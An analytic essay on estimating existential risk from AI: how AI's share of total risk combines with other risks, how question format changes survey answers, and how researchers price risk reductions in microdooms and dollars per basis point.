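The share of total risk that LEAP experts attribute to AI also depends on how fast AI advances. With slow progress, they put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% and AI's share at roughly 30%, which implies a total risk of about 7% and leaves about 5% for everything else. With rapid progress, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10%, which also leaves 5%. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians, but it suggests that the experts expect faster progress to add AI risk without changing the other risks much.

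### What removing the AI risk would achieve

If AI makes up 60% of the risk, it seems that removing the AI risk would remove 60% of the total. It would normally remove less, because a humanity that survived AI could still die of something else. Let a be the risk from AI and b the risk from everything else. If the two are independent, humanity has to survive both, and the chance that at least one catastrophe happens is

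total = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

With Ord's figures, a is 10% and the total is 1 in 6. The chance of surviving everything is therefore 5/6. Dividing that by the 90% chance of surviving AI gives a 92.6% chance of surviving the other risks, so b is 7.4%. Removing the AI risk would lower the total from 16.7% to 7.4%, a fall of 9.3 percentage points instead of 10. The missing 0.7 points are ab, the probability that both catastrophes would have happened.

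Independence is a convenient assumption, and the risks may well be connected. Suppose there is an even chance that the great powers will cooperate this century, and that cooperation would remove all existential risk. If they don't cooperate, AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other risks together have a 16.7% chance. AI's overall risk is still 10% and the total is still 1 in 6, but both dangers now occur in the same futures. Removing the AI risk lowers the total by only 8.3 points. The results for different connections, all with the same 10% and the same total, are as follows:

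| Connection between AI and other risks | Other risks | Chance of both | Fall if AI risk disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never both (mutually exclusive) | 6.7% | 0% | 10 points |
| Independent | 7.4% | 0.7% | 9.3 points |
| Both depend on cooperation | 8.3% | 1.7% | 8.3 points |
| Something else always strikes whenever AI does | 16.7% | 10% | 0 points |

If AI does not cause human extinction in 2060, people will still face the other dangers in later years. The first row can look like the natural choice despite this, because humanity can die out only once, and counting only the cause that strikes first gives figures that add up.

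In a forum exchange with Jonas, a reader asked about causes shared by different risks, such as a low chance of recovery after civilisation collapses. If survivors could not rebuild, every danger capable of causing a collapse would be worse. Jonas accepted that the uncertainties might be connected but thought they would often be independent. The separate entries in Ord's table, as reproduced by Aird (MichaelA in the forum commentary), add up to 19%, or combine to 17.8% if the risks are independent. Ord's stated total is 16.7%. Positive correlation could explain the lower total, but so could rounding, since Ord offered the entries only as orders of magnitude.

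In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord observed that the odd effects of combining risks matter very little when all the risks are close to zero, as the philosopher Adam Elga noted in a forum discussion. For the superforecasters' estimates of 0.38% for AI and 1% in total, the correction for independent risks is about 0.002 percentage points. A strong correlation would still matter, however small the risks. If something else would have killed everyone in every future where AI does, removing the AI risk would not reduce the total, whether the AI risk is 0.38% or 10%.

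When risks are large, the effects of reducing one of them can be very counterintuitive. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Doubling the second chance to 80% makes the chance of surviving both 3.2%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% makes it 3.6%, so a gain of 5 percentage points does more good than a gain of 40.

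Few people think the real risks are nearly that high. Elga calculated that if the chance of surviving one risk is 90% and the chance of surviving another is 99%, a small improvement in the first chance is worth 10% more than the same improvement in the second. With Ord's survival chances of 90% for AI and 92.6% for everything else, the difference is only about 3%.

Ord's share also combines futures with and without AI more intelligent than humanity. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% came from a 50% chance of creating such a system this century and a 20% chance of losing control of the future if that happens. If the other risks stay at 7.4%, AI's share is 77% in the futures where such a system is created and zero in the others.

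### Catastrophes with several causes

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a pathogen that kills everyone. That could count as an AI catastrophe, a biological catastrophe, or both, and the choice can greatly change AI's share of total extinction risk.

Forecasters disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. One team in the 2022 tournament described a military cyberweapon that learns to improve itself and then starts a nuclear war as an example of an AI catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 2026 study of 272 experts, counts people's misuse of AI in weapons or cyberattacks as a risk from AI. The LEAP question was about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", but respondents still disagreed about how broadly to read that phrase. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every possible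 cause of catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share saw the other dangers as serious in their own right.

Ord's category is "unaligned AI", and Aird could not tell how much it includes. It clearly covers a system that seizes control against its makers' wishes. It may or may not cover a system that obeys a tyrant, or one that upsets the balance between nuclear powers while working as its designers intended. Ord's table has no other entry for AI, so if the 10% leaves out the last two cases, AI's share of his total could be above 60%.

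AI's share of total extinction risk depends on which catastrophes are attributed to it. Suppose the total risk is 10%, made up of 5% from AI systems acting on their own, 3% from pandemics that people could cause only with AI's help, and 2% from dangers unrelated to AI. If only the systems acting on their own count, AI's share is 50%. If every catastrophe that would not have happened without AI counts, its share is 80%. The pandemics are then counted twice, once in AI's share and once as their own 30%, so the three shares add up to 130%.

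Shares of extinction risk can add up to more than 100% because they can overlap, which is fine as long as nobody treats them as separate parts of the total. Epidemiologists can attribute the same death to both lung cancer and smoking. Ord likewise separates direct risks from risk factors, which make other catastrophes more likely. He told Wiblin and colleagues that wars between great powers effectively add more than a percentage point of existential risk this century. He put the direct risk from climate change at 0.1%, but Aird records Ord's rough guess that eliminating climate change would lower the total risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Adding the contributions of risk factors to the direct risks would count some catastrophes twice.

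Which risks should count toward AI's share depends on the decision being made. Someone working on how to keep AI systems under human control needs to know the risk from systems acting on their own. A regulator deciding whether a model may answer questions about pathogens also needs to know the risk from people who misuse it.

### Using the share to set priorities

A large AI share is a good reason to look at AI first, because work on a cause can remove at most the risk that cause contributes. If AI contributes 38% of the total and asteroids a fraction of 1%, eliminating the asteroid risk entirely would reduce the total less than a modest cut in the risk from AI would.

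Ord also proposed a Principle of Proportionality. If several risks are equally easy to reduce, or nobody knows which is easier, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their shares of the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a challenge to find flaws in the book, praised Ord's mathematics of combining risks but objected that he had not justified this principle. The critique traced the principle to an earlier article that offered it only as a conjecture.

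The principle does follow if every doubling of spending removes the same fraction of any risk. The benefit of another dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent on it, and that ratio is the same for every risk only when each risk's share of spending matches its share of the total risk. The critics doubted that money reduces AI risk and pandemic risk equally well. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas there is no agreed account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. This could make AI risk harder to reduce, but it could also mean that there are still cheap discoveries to make.

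Even if the principle is right, it describes how the world should ideally divide its whole budget, but a donor wants to know where the next dollar does the most good. Suppose AI makes up 60% of the risk and receives $600 million a year, while another danger makes up 3% and receives $10 million. Under the doubling rule, an extra dollar spent on the smaller danger removes three times as much risk as one spent on AI.

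The tournament participants' answers about how to divide money may reflect this difference. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. But when the organisers asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggested that they may have thought AI was underfunded at present but that nuclear risk deserved more money overall. The wording may also explain the change in ranking, because the $10,000 question was about existential risk and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk. The superforecasters rated AI above nuclear weapons for extinction but below them for catastrophe.

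The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* lists two limits of comparing risks by their share of the total. First, the comparison assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad, which is false if one of them creates suffering on an enormous scale. Second, it leaves out benefits. Ord noted that AI could help humanity achieve its potential as well as destroy it, so AI's share of the risk is a poor guide to whether the world would be better off without AI.

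People find these allocations hard even when they have all the numbers. Elga and his colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters, telling them how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce it. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggested showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, instead of asking them to compare the risks one at a time.

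## How the wording and number format change the estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction risk alongside its 2022 tournament. When it later asked people from the same sample the question in a different format, their median answer was hundreds of thousands of times lower.

### One sample, two formats

In the first survey, 912 college graduates gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled wondering whether the tournament had been worth the trouble when they could have "just asked random people on the internet."

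For the follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), as quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

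| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| AI share | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |

The factors come from dividing 15 million by 20 and 30 million by 50. A gap this large can determine whether a claim about risk reduction makes sense. If the total risk is 5%, a project that lowers it by one basis point removes 1/500 of it. If the total risk is 1 in 15 million, one basis point is 1,500 times the whole risk, so no project could reduce the risk by that much.

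AI's share of the risk hardly changed. However, each share is one median divided by another, so it may not match the typical respondent's own share. People may have a steadier view of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large each danger is, or they may have written similar tiny numbers for both questions.

### The format or the examples

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which change lowered the estimates. The institute had also asked these people the same question before, and someone who first answered 5% may suspect that was too high when the question comes again with a list of very rare events.

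Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the format would matter even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and other long shots, and percentages for things like elections. To this reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" like a high one. Another reader suspected the examples were the cause and proposed an experiment. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.00001% for the newborn president. The other would see common events written as "1 in X", such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples are responsible, the first group should give the lower estimates.

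Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute asked the public again after cutting the rarest event from its list of examples, and that several people chose the lowest number left. They were using the list as a ranking, to say that extinction was as unlikely as anything on it, and would have chosen the last entry whether it was one in a million or one in a billion. Karger noted that this could mean their probabilities are badly off, or just that they were trying to convey that the risk is very low. Either way, the 1 in 15 million is no better than the 5% as a measure of what the public believes.

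Examples don't always push estimates down. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she knew something about how deaths from stings compare with deaths from lightning, whereas few people know anything about how the chance of human extinction compares with the chance of a newborn becoming president.

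### Whether the experts' figures are anchored too

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number that one has just seen or that the question suggests. The reader who drew attention to the survey argued that examples of very rare events pull answers down, while a request for a percentage pulls them into the range from 1 to 99. If so, the experts' medians of a few percent might also result from the format. The reader wondered whether the typical AI expert would have put the risk at 1 in 50,000 if asked differently.

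An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably affected the tournament less, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than the public is. The reader accepted both points but replied that the effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be large. For example, the format might lower superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would then become about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the disagreement between the two groups would nearly disappear.

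The tournament's own forecasts are some evidence against an effect that large. On the same percentage scale, the median superforecaster gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, for 2030 and 0.38% for another date, so the format did not keep their answers above 1%. However, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001% in the percentage format, so the later collapse in their estimates happened despite their willingness to use small decimals. Mathematical training does not guarantee good judgement of small probabilities either. In an experiment that Preston and Baratta published in 1948, professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones, just as students did.

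The 5% from the 2023 survey of AI authors seems more sensitive to wording and number format than the tournament's figures, because the AI authors answered a questionnaire while tournament participants spent months on their forecasts. Nobody knows how much either number would change. By September 2024, the institute had not repeated its "1 in X" experiment with experts or superforecasters.

Well-informed people outside forecasting can also mean something unexpected by a percentage. Karger described a podcast on which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. By his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and would err on the low side, then suggested about 15%. Many people who consider themselves worried about AI would give a lower number.

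### Testing answers about very small probabilities

People usually ignore unlikely events, as if their probability were zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them, according to Avital Morris, who wrote with the institute about its plans after the tournament. A survey about extinction has to ask people to think about an unlikely event, so the question itself may raise their estimates.

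The answer scale can also distort estimates. In an experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants read that a medicine had a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of causing a side effect, then rated their own risk on a scale that allowed only whole percentages. Anyone who fully believed the 0.01% figure had to answer either 0% or 1%, and 1% is a hundred times too high. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), experts found the paper's method easier than any they had used before, but confirmed when asked that its probability scale had hardly any room for answers very close to 0 or 1.

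Morris and the institute worried about forecasters who cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a thousandfold difference. Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't, policymakers should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. A reader replied that people would often write 0.001% when they meant something far smaller, and seldom the reverse, because they rarely think about probabilities as small as 0.000001%. If that is right, taking the median of a group won't remove the error, because most of the group is wrong in the same direction.

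Karger described an experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that asks people in different ways to estimate the chance of rare events, such as being killed by lightning or by a falling fridge, and compares their answers with the known rates. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not know whether this would hold up with more data. The institute also planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth.

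Success on such tests would only partly carry over to forecasting human extinction, which, unlike deaths from lightning, has no base rate, meaning a record of how often it happened before. Karger proposes approaching the hard questions in steps. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, where the record still helps but changes in technology make it less reliable.

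### A different outcome and a longer period

Changing what a question covers can affect the estimates as much as changing its number format. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. The institute also asked both groups about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. These included extinction caused by AI, and cases in which AI led to both a fall of at least half in the human population and a large drop in wellbeing. For this broader question, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptical group 30%.

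The two groups disagree widely on the first question but nearly agree on the second. Karger concluded that much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. That is plausible, since both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the second question changed the outcome as well as the period. It counted disasters that leave billions of survivors, which may explain some of the apparent agreement.

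### How readers judge the same risk in different formats

Number formats affect people who read an estimate as well as people who make one. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* reports an experiment in which 534 people read about the same increase in the immigration rate, either as a percentage or as "1 in X". Of the 277 who saw "1 in X", 76.5% called the increase high or very high, compared with 54.1% of the 257 who saw a percentage. The first share is about 1.4 times the second. The odds ratio was 2.77, which can be misread as meaning that almost three times as many people called the increase high.

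Medical risks show the same pattern. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports an experiment in which people perceived a risk as 11 percentage points higher when it was written as "x in 100" instead of as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". One common explanation for differences between formats is denominator neglect, which means that people pay more attention to the number of victims than to the size of the group. Unlike "0.1%", "1 in 1,000" brings to mind one unlucky person.

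Denominator neglect can even make people prefer worse odds, an effect psychologists call ratio bias. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which most people chose an 8 in 100 chance of winning over a 1 in 10 chance. The option they chose has eight winning tickets instead of one, but a lower chance of winning (8% rather than 10%).

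These results are consistent with the institute's survey, where respondents gave much lower estimates in the "1 in X" format. If "1 in 1,000" feels bigger than 0.1%, someone who wants to express that a risk feels small has to choose a larger X. But a moderate shift in how high a number feels is unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000, which is a reason to suspect that the examples caused most of the difference. This comparison is loose, since nobody can convert points on a rating scale into a factor. The COVID-19 experiment also included no risk below 0.1%, and its results weakly suggested that the formats might differ less for smaller risks.

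Dividing a risk into parts makes it seem smaller. The experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* compared people who saw one total probability with people who saw the same total split into several probabilities. In a sample of about 390, splitting the total made the outcome seem less likely by 0.70 standard deviations. A pie chart reduced the difference to 0.23, and it disappeared when participants had to do a maths problem. A list of extinction risks by cause may therefore lead readers to underestimate the total, and giving the total next to the list should help.

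Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. *Words or numbers?*, a review of trials on medicine leaflets, pooled 10 comparisons covering 892 observations. People thought a side effect was more likely when they read its frequency in words than when they read it in numbers, by between 0.8 and 1.4 points on a rating scale. The trials varied considerably, and the figure for rare side effects came from a single comparison. Still, a reader told only that a risk is "rare" may well think it is more common than the writer means.

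### Absolute and relative changes

Whether two groups appear to have moved closer together can depend on whether the gap between their estimates is measured as a difference or a ratio. During the tournament, AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger thought there had been little convergence for anyone who cares about ratios. The change is also hard to interpret because about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

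With a risk reduction, the gap between the two descriptions can be far wider. Each row of this table describes a project that lowers the risk of extinction by exactly one basis point:

| Starting risk | New risk | Relative reduction | Change in "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.99% | 0.2% | 1 in 20 to 1 in 20.04 |
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,111 |
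| 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

All four projects have the same 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, but they can look very different depending on how the change in risk is expressed. A fundraiser could truthfully say that the last project halves the risk of human extinction, and a critic could say that it lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. In the first row, the relative reduction is also small, and writing the change as "1 in 20 to 1 in 20.04" makes the project look pointless.

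Stating a reduction in relative terms exaggerates a project's benefit most when the starting risk is low. "A 1 in 10,000 chance of saving humanity" probably feels larger than "0.01 percentage points", if the results on immigration and COVID-19 carry over. "100 microdooms" may feel larger still, because ratio bias leads people to focus on the 100. Percentages with several zeros make a reduction feel smaller, as does splitting a programme's benefit into many small parts. None of the experiments tested reductions in extinction risk, so these are extrapolations from much larger and more familiar probabilities.

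Giving both the starting risk and the new risk lets readers work out the relative and absolute reductions. Both should use the same denominator, as in "from 300 in 10,000 to 299 in 10,000". Readers can then see that the change is small compared with the starting risk and that it amounts to 1 in 10,000.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the starting risk, which the format of a survey may have influenced. If a project removes 1% of the extinction risk from AI, the absolute reduction is 3 basis points using the AI experts' estimate of 3%, 0.38 basis points using the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 1 in 3 billion using the public's second answer of 1 in 30 million.

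## How researchers arrive at figures for tiny risk reductions

Researchers can't measure a 1% or one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk from AI, so they assume a large reduction and divide it by the number of people, dollars or years they think it would take. For example, they might start by assuming that a huge AI safety field, meaning research and policy work aimed at preventing AI catastrophes, could lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Any error in the large assumption carries over to the tiny figure. The 1% reduction that some long-run models use for biosecurity spending is also a guess.

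### One more AI safety worker

A simple model that effective altruists have discussed online estimates how many microdooms one extra AI safety worker averts. Its author assumed that 350 people work in the field, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of the ideal size would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. The author also assumed logarithmic returns, so every tenfold increase in the workforce brings the same benefit. Under these assumptions, the next person to make a career in AI safety would avert 49 microdooms.

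A standard logarithmic curve reproduces this result almost exactly:

reduction from n workers = 0.2 × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)

effect of worker 351 = 0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.2 × 0.002853 ÷ 11.513 = 0.0000496

On this curve, each tenfold increase in workers lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, so the first ten workers achieve as much as the last 90,000. The curve implies that the existing 350 workers have already lowered the risk by 10.2 points, which is very generous to the field. The forecaster NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, put the whole AI safety community's effect between 0.01% and 2%. If the 350 have achieved nothing yet and the full 20-point reduction is still to come, the next worker averts 101 microdooms instead of 50.

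Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Original value | New value | Microdooms averted by the next worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 50 |
| Current workforce | 350 | 1,100 | 16 |
| Current workforce | 350 | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| Ideal workforce | 100,000 | 10,000 | 62 |
| Ideal workforce | 100,000 | 10 million | 35 |
| Reduction at ideal size | 20 points | 2 points | 5 |
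| Reduction at ideal size | 20 points | 0.38 points | 0.9 |

The size of the ideal workforce has little effect on the answer, though it looks like the most arbitrary input. Making it a thousand times larger reduces the answer by less than half. The size of the current workforce matters far more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical, up from 400 in 2022. The count is partly guesswork, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. One reader noticed that the revisions to past years had all been upward and suggested the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. That would reduce the next worker's contribution to between 8 and 11 microdooms.

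The assumed reduction matters most, because the answer is proportional to it. In every version of the model, an extra worker averts at least one microdoom, but the model assumes that AI risk is above 20%. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, a field of 100,000 people that removed all of the risk would lower it by only 0.38 percentage points. An extra worker would then avert 0.9 microdooms in a workforce of 350 and 0.3 in a workforce of 1,100.

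The same author also made a linear estimate. If growing from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 new workers averts about 10 microdooms.

### Unequal workers

A few researchers may account for most of the reduction in risk. The second model assumes that 10% of the people have 90% of the impact and that the current 350 workers lower the risk by 10 points in total. The average is then 0.1 ÷ 350, or 286 microdooms per person. The median worker would avert 31, and someone at the 90th percentile would avert 269, still below the average. The top 35 people would avert about 2,600 each.

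In both models, the existing workers together reduce the risk by about 10 percentage points. The models' figures differ by a factor of almost six because 286 microdooms is the average contribution of those workers, while 49 is what one more person would add. On a logarithmic curve, the average is ln(350), or 5.9, times the contribution of the next worker. The relevant starting point for someone choosing a career is therefore 49. For someone who expects to be a typical worker and not a star, scaling that down in the proportion of 31 to 286 leaves about 5 microdooms.

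A more recent model starts from sceptical assumptions. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, a first-year university student's attempt to choose a career, assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done removes 5% of the remaining risk. A new graduate would add 1.7 years of research, adjusted for inexperience, to a total of 15,000 before advanced AI arrives. Hazem put the chance of catastrophe at 0.75%, and assumed a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have filled the job. Adding 1.7 to 15,000 is 0.00016 of a doubling, so the calculation is

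0.75% × 5% × 0.00016 × 30% ≈ 0.00000002

This is about 0.02 microdooms, or roughly twice that based on Hazem's published totals. Both figures are less than a thousandth of 49 microdooms.

Hazem acknowledged that the 5% came from a forum comment suggesting 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured it. The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but nearly six weeks after publication, a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Using that figure would make the answer 33 times larger. In most fields, an error of that size would produce a result that contradicted some observation, but here there were no observations to check the result against. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

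### Dollars per basis point

In 2021, a user of the EA Forum called Linch asked how many dollars effective altruists should be willing to trade for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. The answers ran from tens of millions to tens of billions and beyond. The table shows some of them, along with an estimate from the funder Open Philanthropy that came up in the discussion:

| Method | Dollars per basis point |
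|---|---|
| Work back from an assumed advantage over global health grants | 34 million to 340 million |
| Judge which grants funders would be willing to make | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Guess how much the risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion | 154 million |
| Price the lives of people alive today at $5,000 each | 3.5 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved | 20 billion |
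| Price present and future lives, discounting the future at 5% a year | 70 billion |

The person who used the first method admitted that it assumed its conclusion. They assumed that grants to reduce existential risk are 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as good global health grants, which save a child's life for about $4,250. A basis point of extinction risk corresponds to 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive. Saving that many people at $4,250 each would cost $3.4 billion, and dividing that by 100 and by 10 gives the range of $34 million to $340 million. The result contains no information about existential risk projects beyond the assumed ratio, so it can't support that ratio.

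Linch also worked backwards to get a range of 100 million to 1 billion dollars, starting from one unnamed project that funders had recently begun to see as worth supporting. In 2022, Linch called the numbers off-the-cuff and worried that others would build on them. NunoSempere mentions an unpublished list of prices based on Linch's numbers.

The $154 million figure comes from two guesses about the total risk. The respondent supposed that effective altruists had $50 billion and that the risk over the next hundred years was 10%, and thought the risk would rise to 10.13% if the movement lost $2 billion. Dividing $2 billion by those 13 basis points gives about $154 million per basis point. Another respondent started at $50 million by asking what sum could comfortably buy a basis point. The answer fell to $25 million when the question was how much they would take away from good projects in exchange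 for a basis point.

Much of the spread in these figures comes from people answering different questions. NunoSempere distinguishes what a basis point of risk reduction is worth from what a funder should pay for it. $3.5 billion might be a fair value for a basis point, but a funder who can buy one for $100 million shouldn't pay more. The Open Philanthropy figure was a floor for comparing existential risk work with global health, not a target price.

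In July 2026, NunoSempere published thresholds, worked out some years earlier, for the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The lower threshold assumes that spending all the money available to the existential risk community, estimated at $3 billion to $15 billion, would be a good outcome if it eliminated a total risk of 7% to 30%. That is about $5.4 million per basis point, so funders should eagerly take any project that cheap. For the upper threshold, NunoSempere imagined a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. In the middle of those ranges, 32 million people earning $63,000 a year for 16 years cost about $32 trillion, or about $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. A project that costs more than this per basis point is probably grossly inefficient.

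A third threshold comes from dividing the cost of the AI safety community by its assumed effect, which gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The median is $27 million, but the mean is $94 billion because in a few of the simulated cases the community achieves almost nothing, which makes each basis point extremely expensive. That mean is misleading for a donor. Suppose a project has an even chance of buying basis points at $1 million or at $1 billion each. The average price is about $500 million, yet a donor who spends $1 million can expect to get about half a basis point, or about $2 million per basis point. Averaging NunoSempere's results as basis points per dollar, then converting back, gives about $7.4 million per basis point.

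*Introducing Impact List* describes a website, released in 2026, that ranks philanthropists by the effects of their donations. For existential risks, the site uses the cost of changing a probability by one in a million. A commenter gave the site's figure for AI safety as $1.2 million, or $120 million per basis point, and noted that this was close to a median of $250 million in earlier research papers. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models did most of the site's research and relied heavily on existing work by effective altruists. The site also doesn't separate average from marginal effects, or account for donations that replace someone else's.

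Arithmetic errors can be as large as the disagreements between researchers. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a model that compares existential risk projects with work on global health and animal welfare. NunoSempere reports that the model's default settings for a large AI project give a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 80 times as much. If the 0.6% is a relative reduction, each basis point costs even more.

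### Work that may raise the risk

All of these calculations assume that safety work helps, but it may not. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) points out that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have sped up the technology it was meant to make safe. Schmied also lists bad regulation, a false sense of security, and activism that turns people against the cause. The researcher Wei Dai, quoted in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on such backfire effects, argues that solving the problems company leaders can see may do harm, because it removes their reasons to wait and leaves less time to solve the problems they can't see.

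Scholars also disagree about whether progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on human values, makes the world safer. In 2024, Inchul Yum argued that it probably doesn't, because a system that reliably obeys is easier for malicious people to use. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini is sceptical of this conclusion.

The effect on the estimates is easy to calculate. If p is the probability that the work helps, then

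expected effect = p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm

Suppose a career either averts 50 microdooms or adds 50. Schmied very tentatively puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at 60%. If the career has the same chance of doing good, it averts 10 microdooms on average. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the odds of doing good get closer to even as one learns about more considerations, and are worse than 51 to 49. At 51%, the career averts 1 microdoom on average, and below 50% it does harm on average.

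The estimate also depends on the size of the possible harm. In Rethink Priorities' default settings, as a reader of Hazem's post reported them, a small AI project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, the effect is good 70% of the time, and a bad outcome raises the risk by 30% as much as a good one lowers it. The possible harm then cancels about an eighth of the expected benefit, but it would cancel more than two-fifths if bad outcomes were as large as good ones.

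Defenders of safety work have several replies to the concern that it can do harm. NunoSempere suggests funding work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally), or accepting a lower expected value. NunoSempere also considers the possibility that safety advocates can no longer do much damage by drawing attention to AI, because everyone is already paying attention. Karnofsky still works in the field and considers it high impact. Commenting on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens advised people to enter the field only if they can explain how earlier safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. He thought this mattered more than adjusting a model's inputs.

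These replies help with harms that people have already thought of. *Quotes* goes further and argues that nobody can weigh a project's good and bad effects precisely enough to call it positive without making an arbitrary judgement. That seems too strong as a claim about every project, but it is a serious problem for estimates as small as a few microdooms. An error in the size of the workforce only changes the estimated size of the benefit, but if the project does more harm than good, the money should have gone elsewhere.

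### Whether the starting risk already includes the work

A starting risk such as Ord's 1 in 6 already allows for future safety work, so subtracting a newcomer's effect from it may count that effect twice. One remedy is to state the assumed effort along with the risk. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky considered the chance of avoiding an AI takeover if the communities and research fields working on the problem hardly grew. An extra worker would clearly add to that effort. Hazem's 30% accounts for a related problem, that someone else might have taken the job. Hazem cited figures from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. The gap suggests that the field turns away many willing people, so a newcomer may well displace someone. It could also mean that few applicants are good enough,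 in which case a strong newcomer would be hard to replace.

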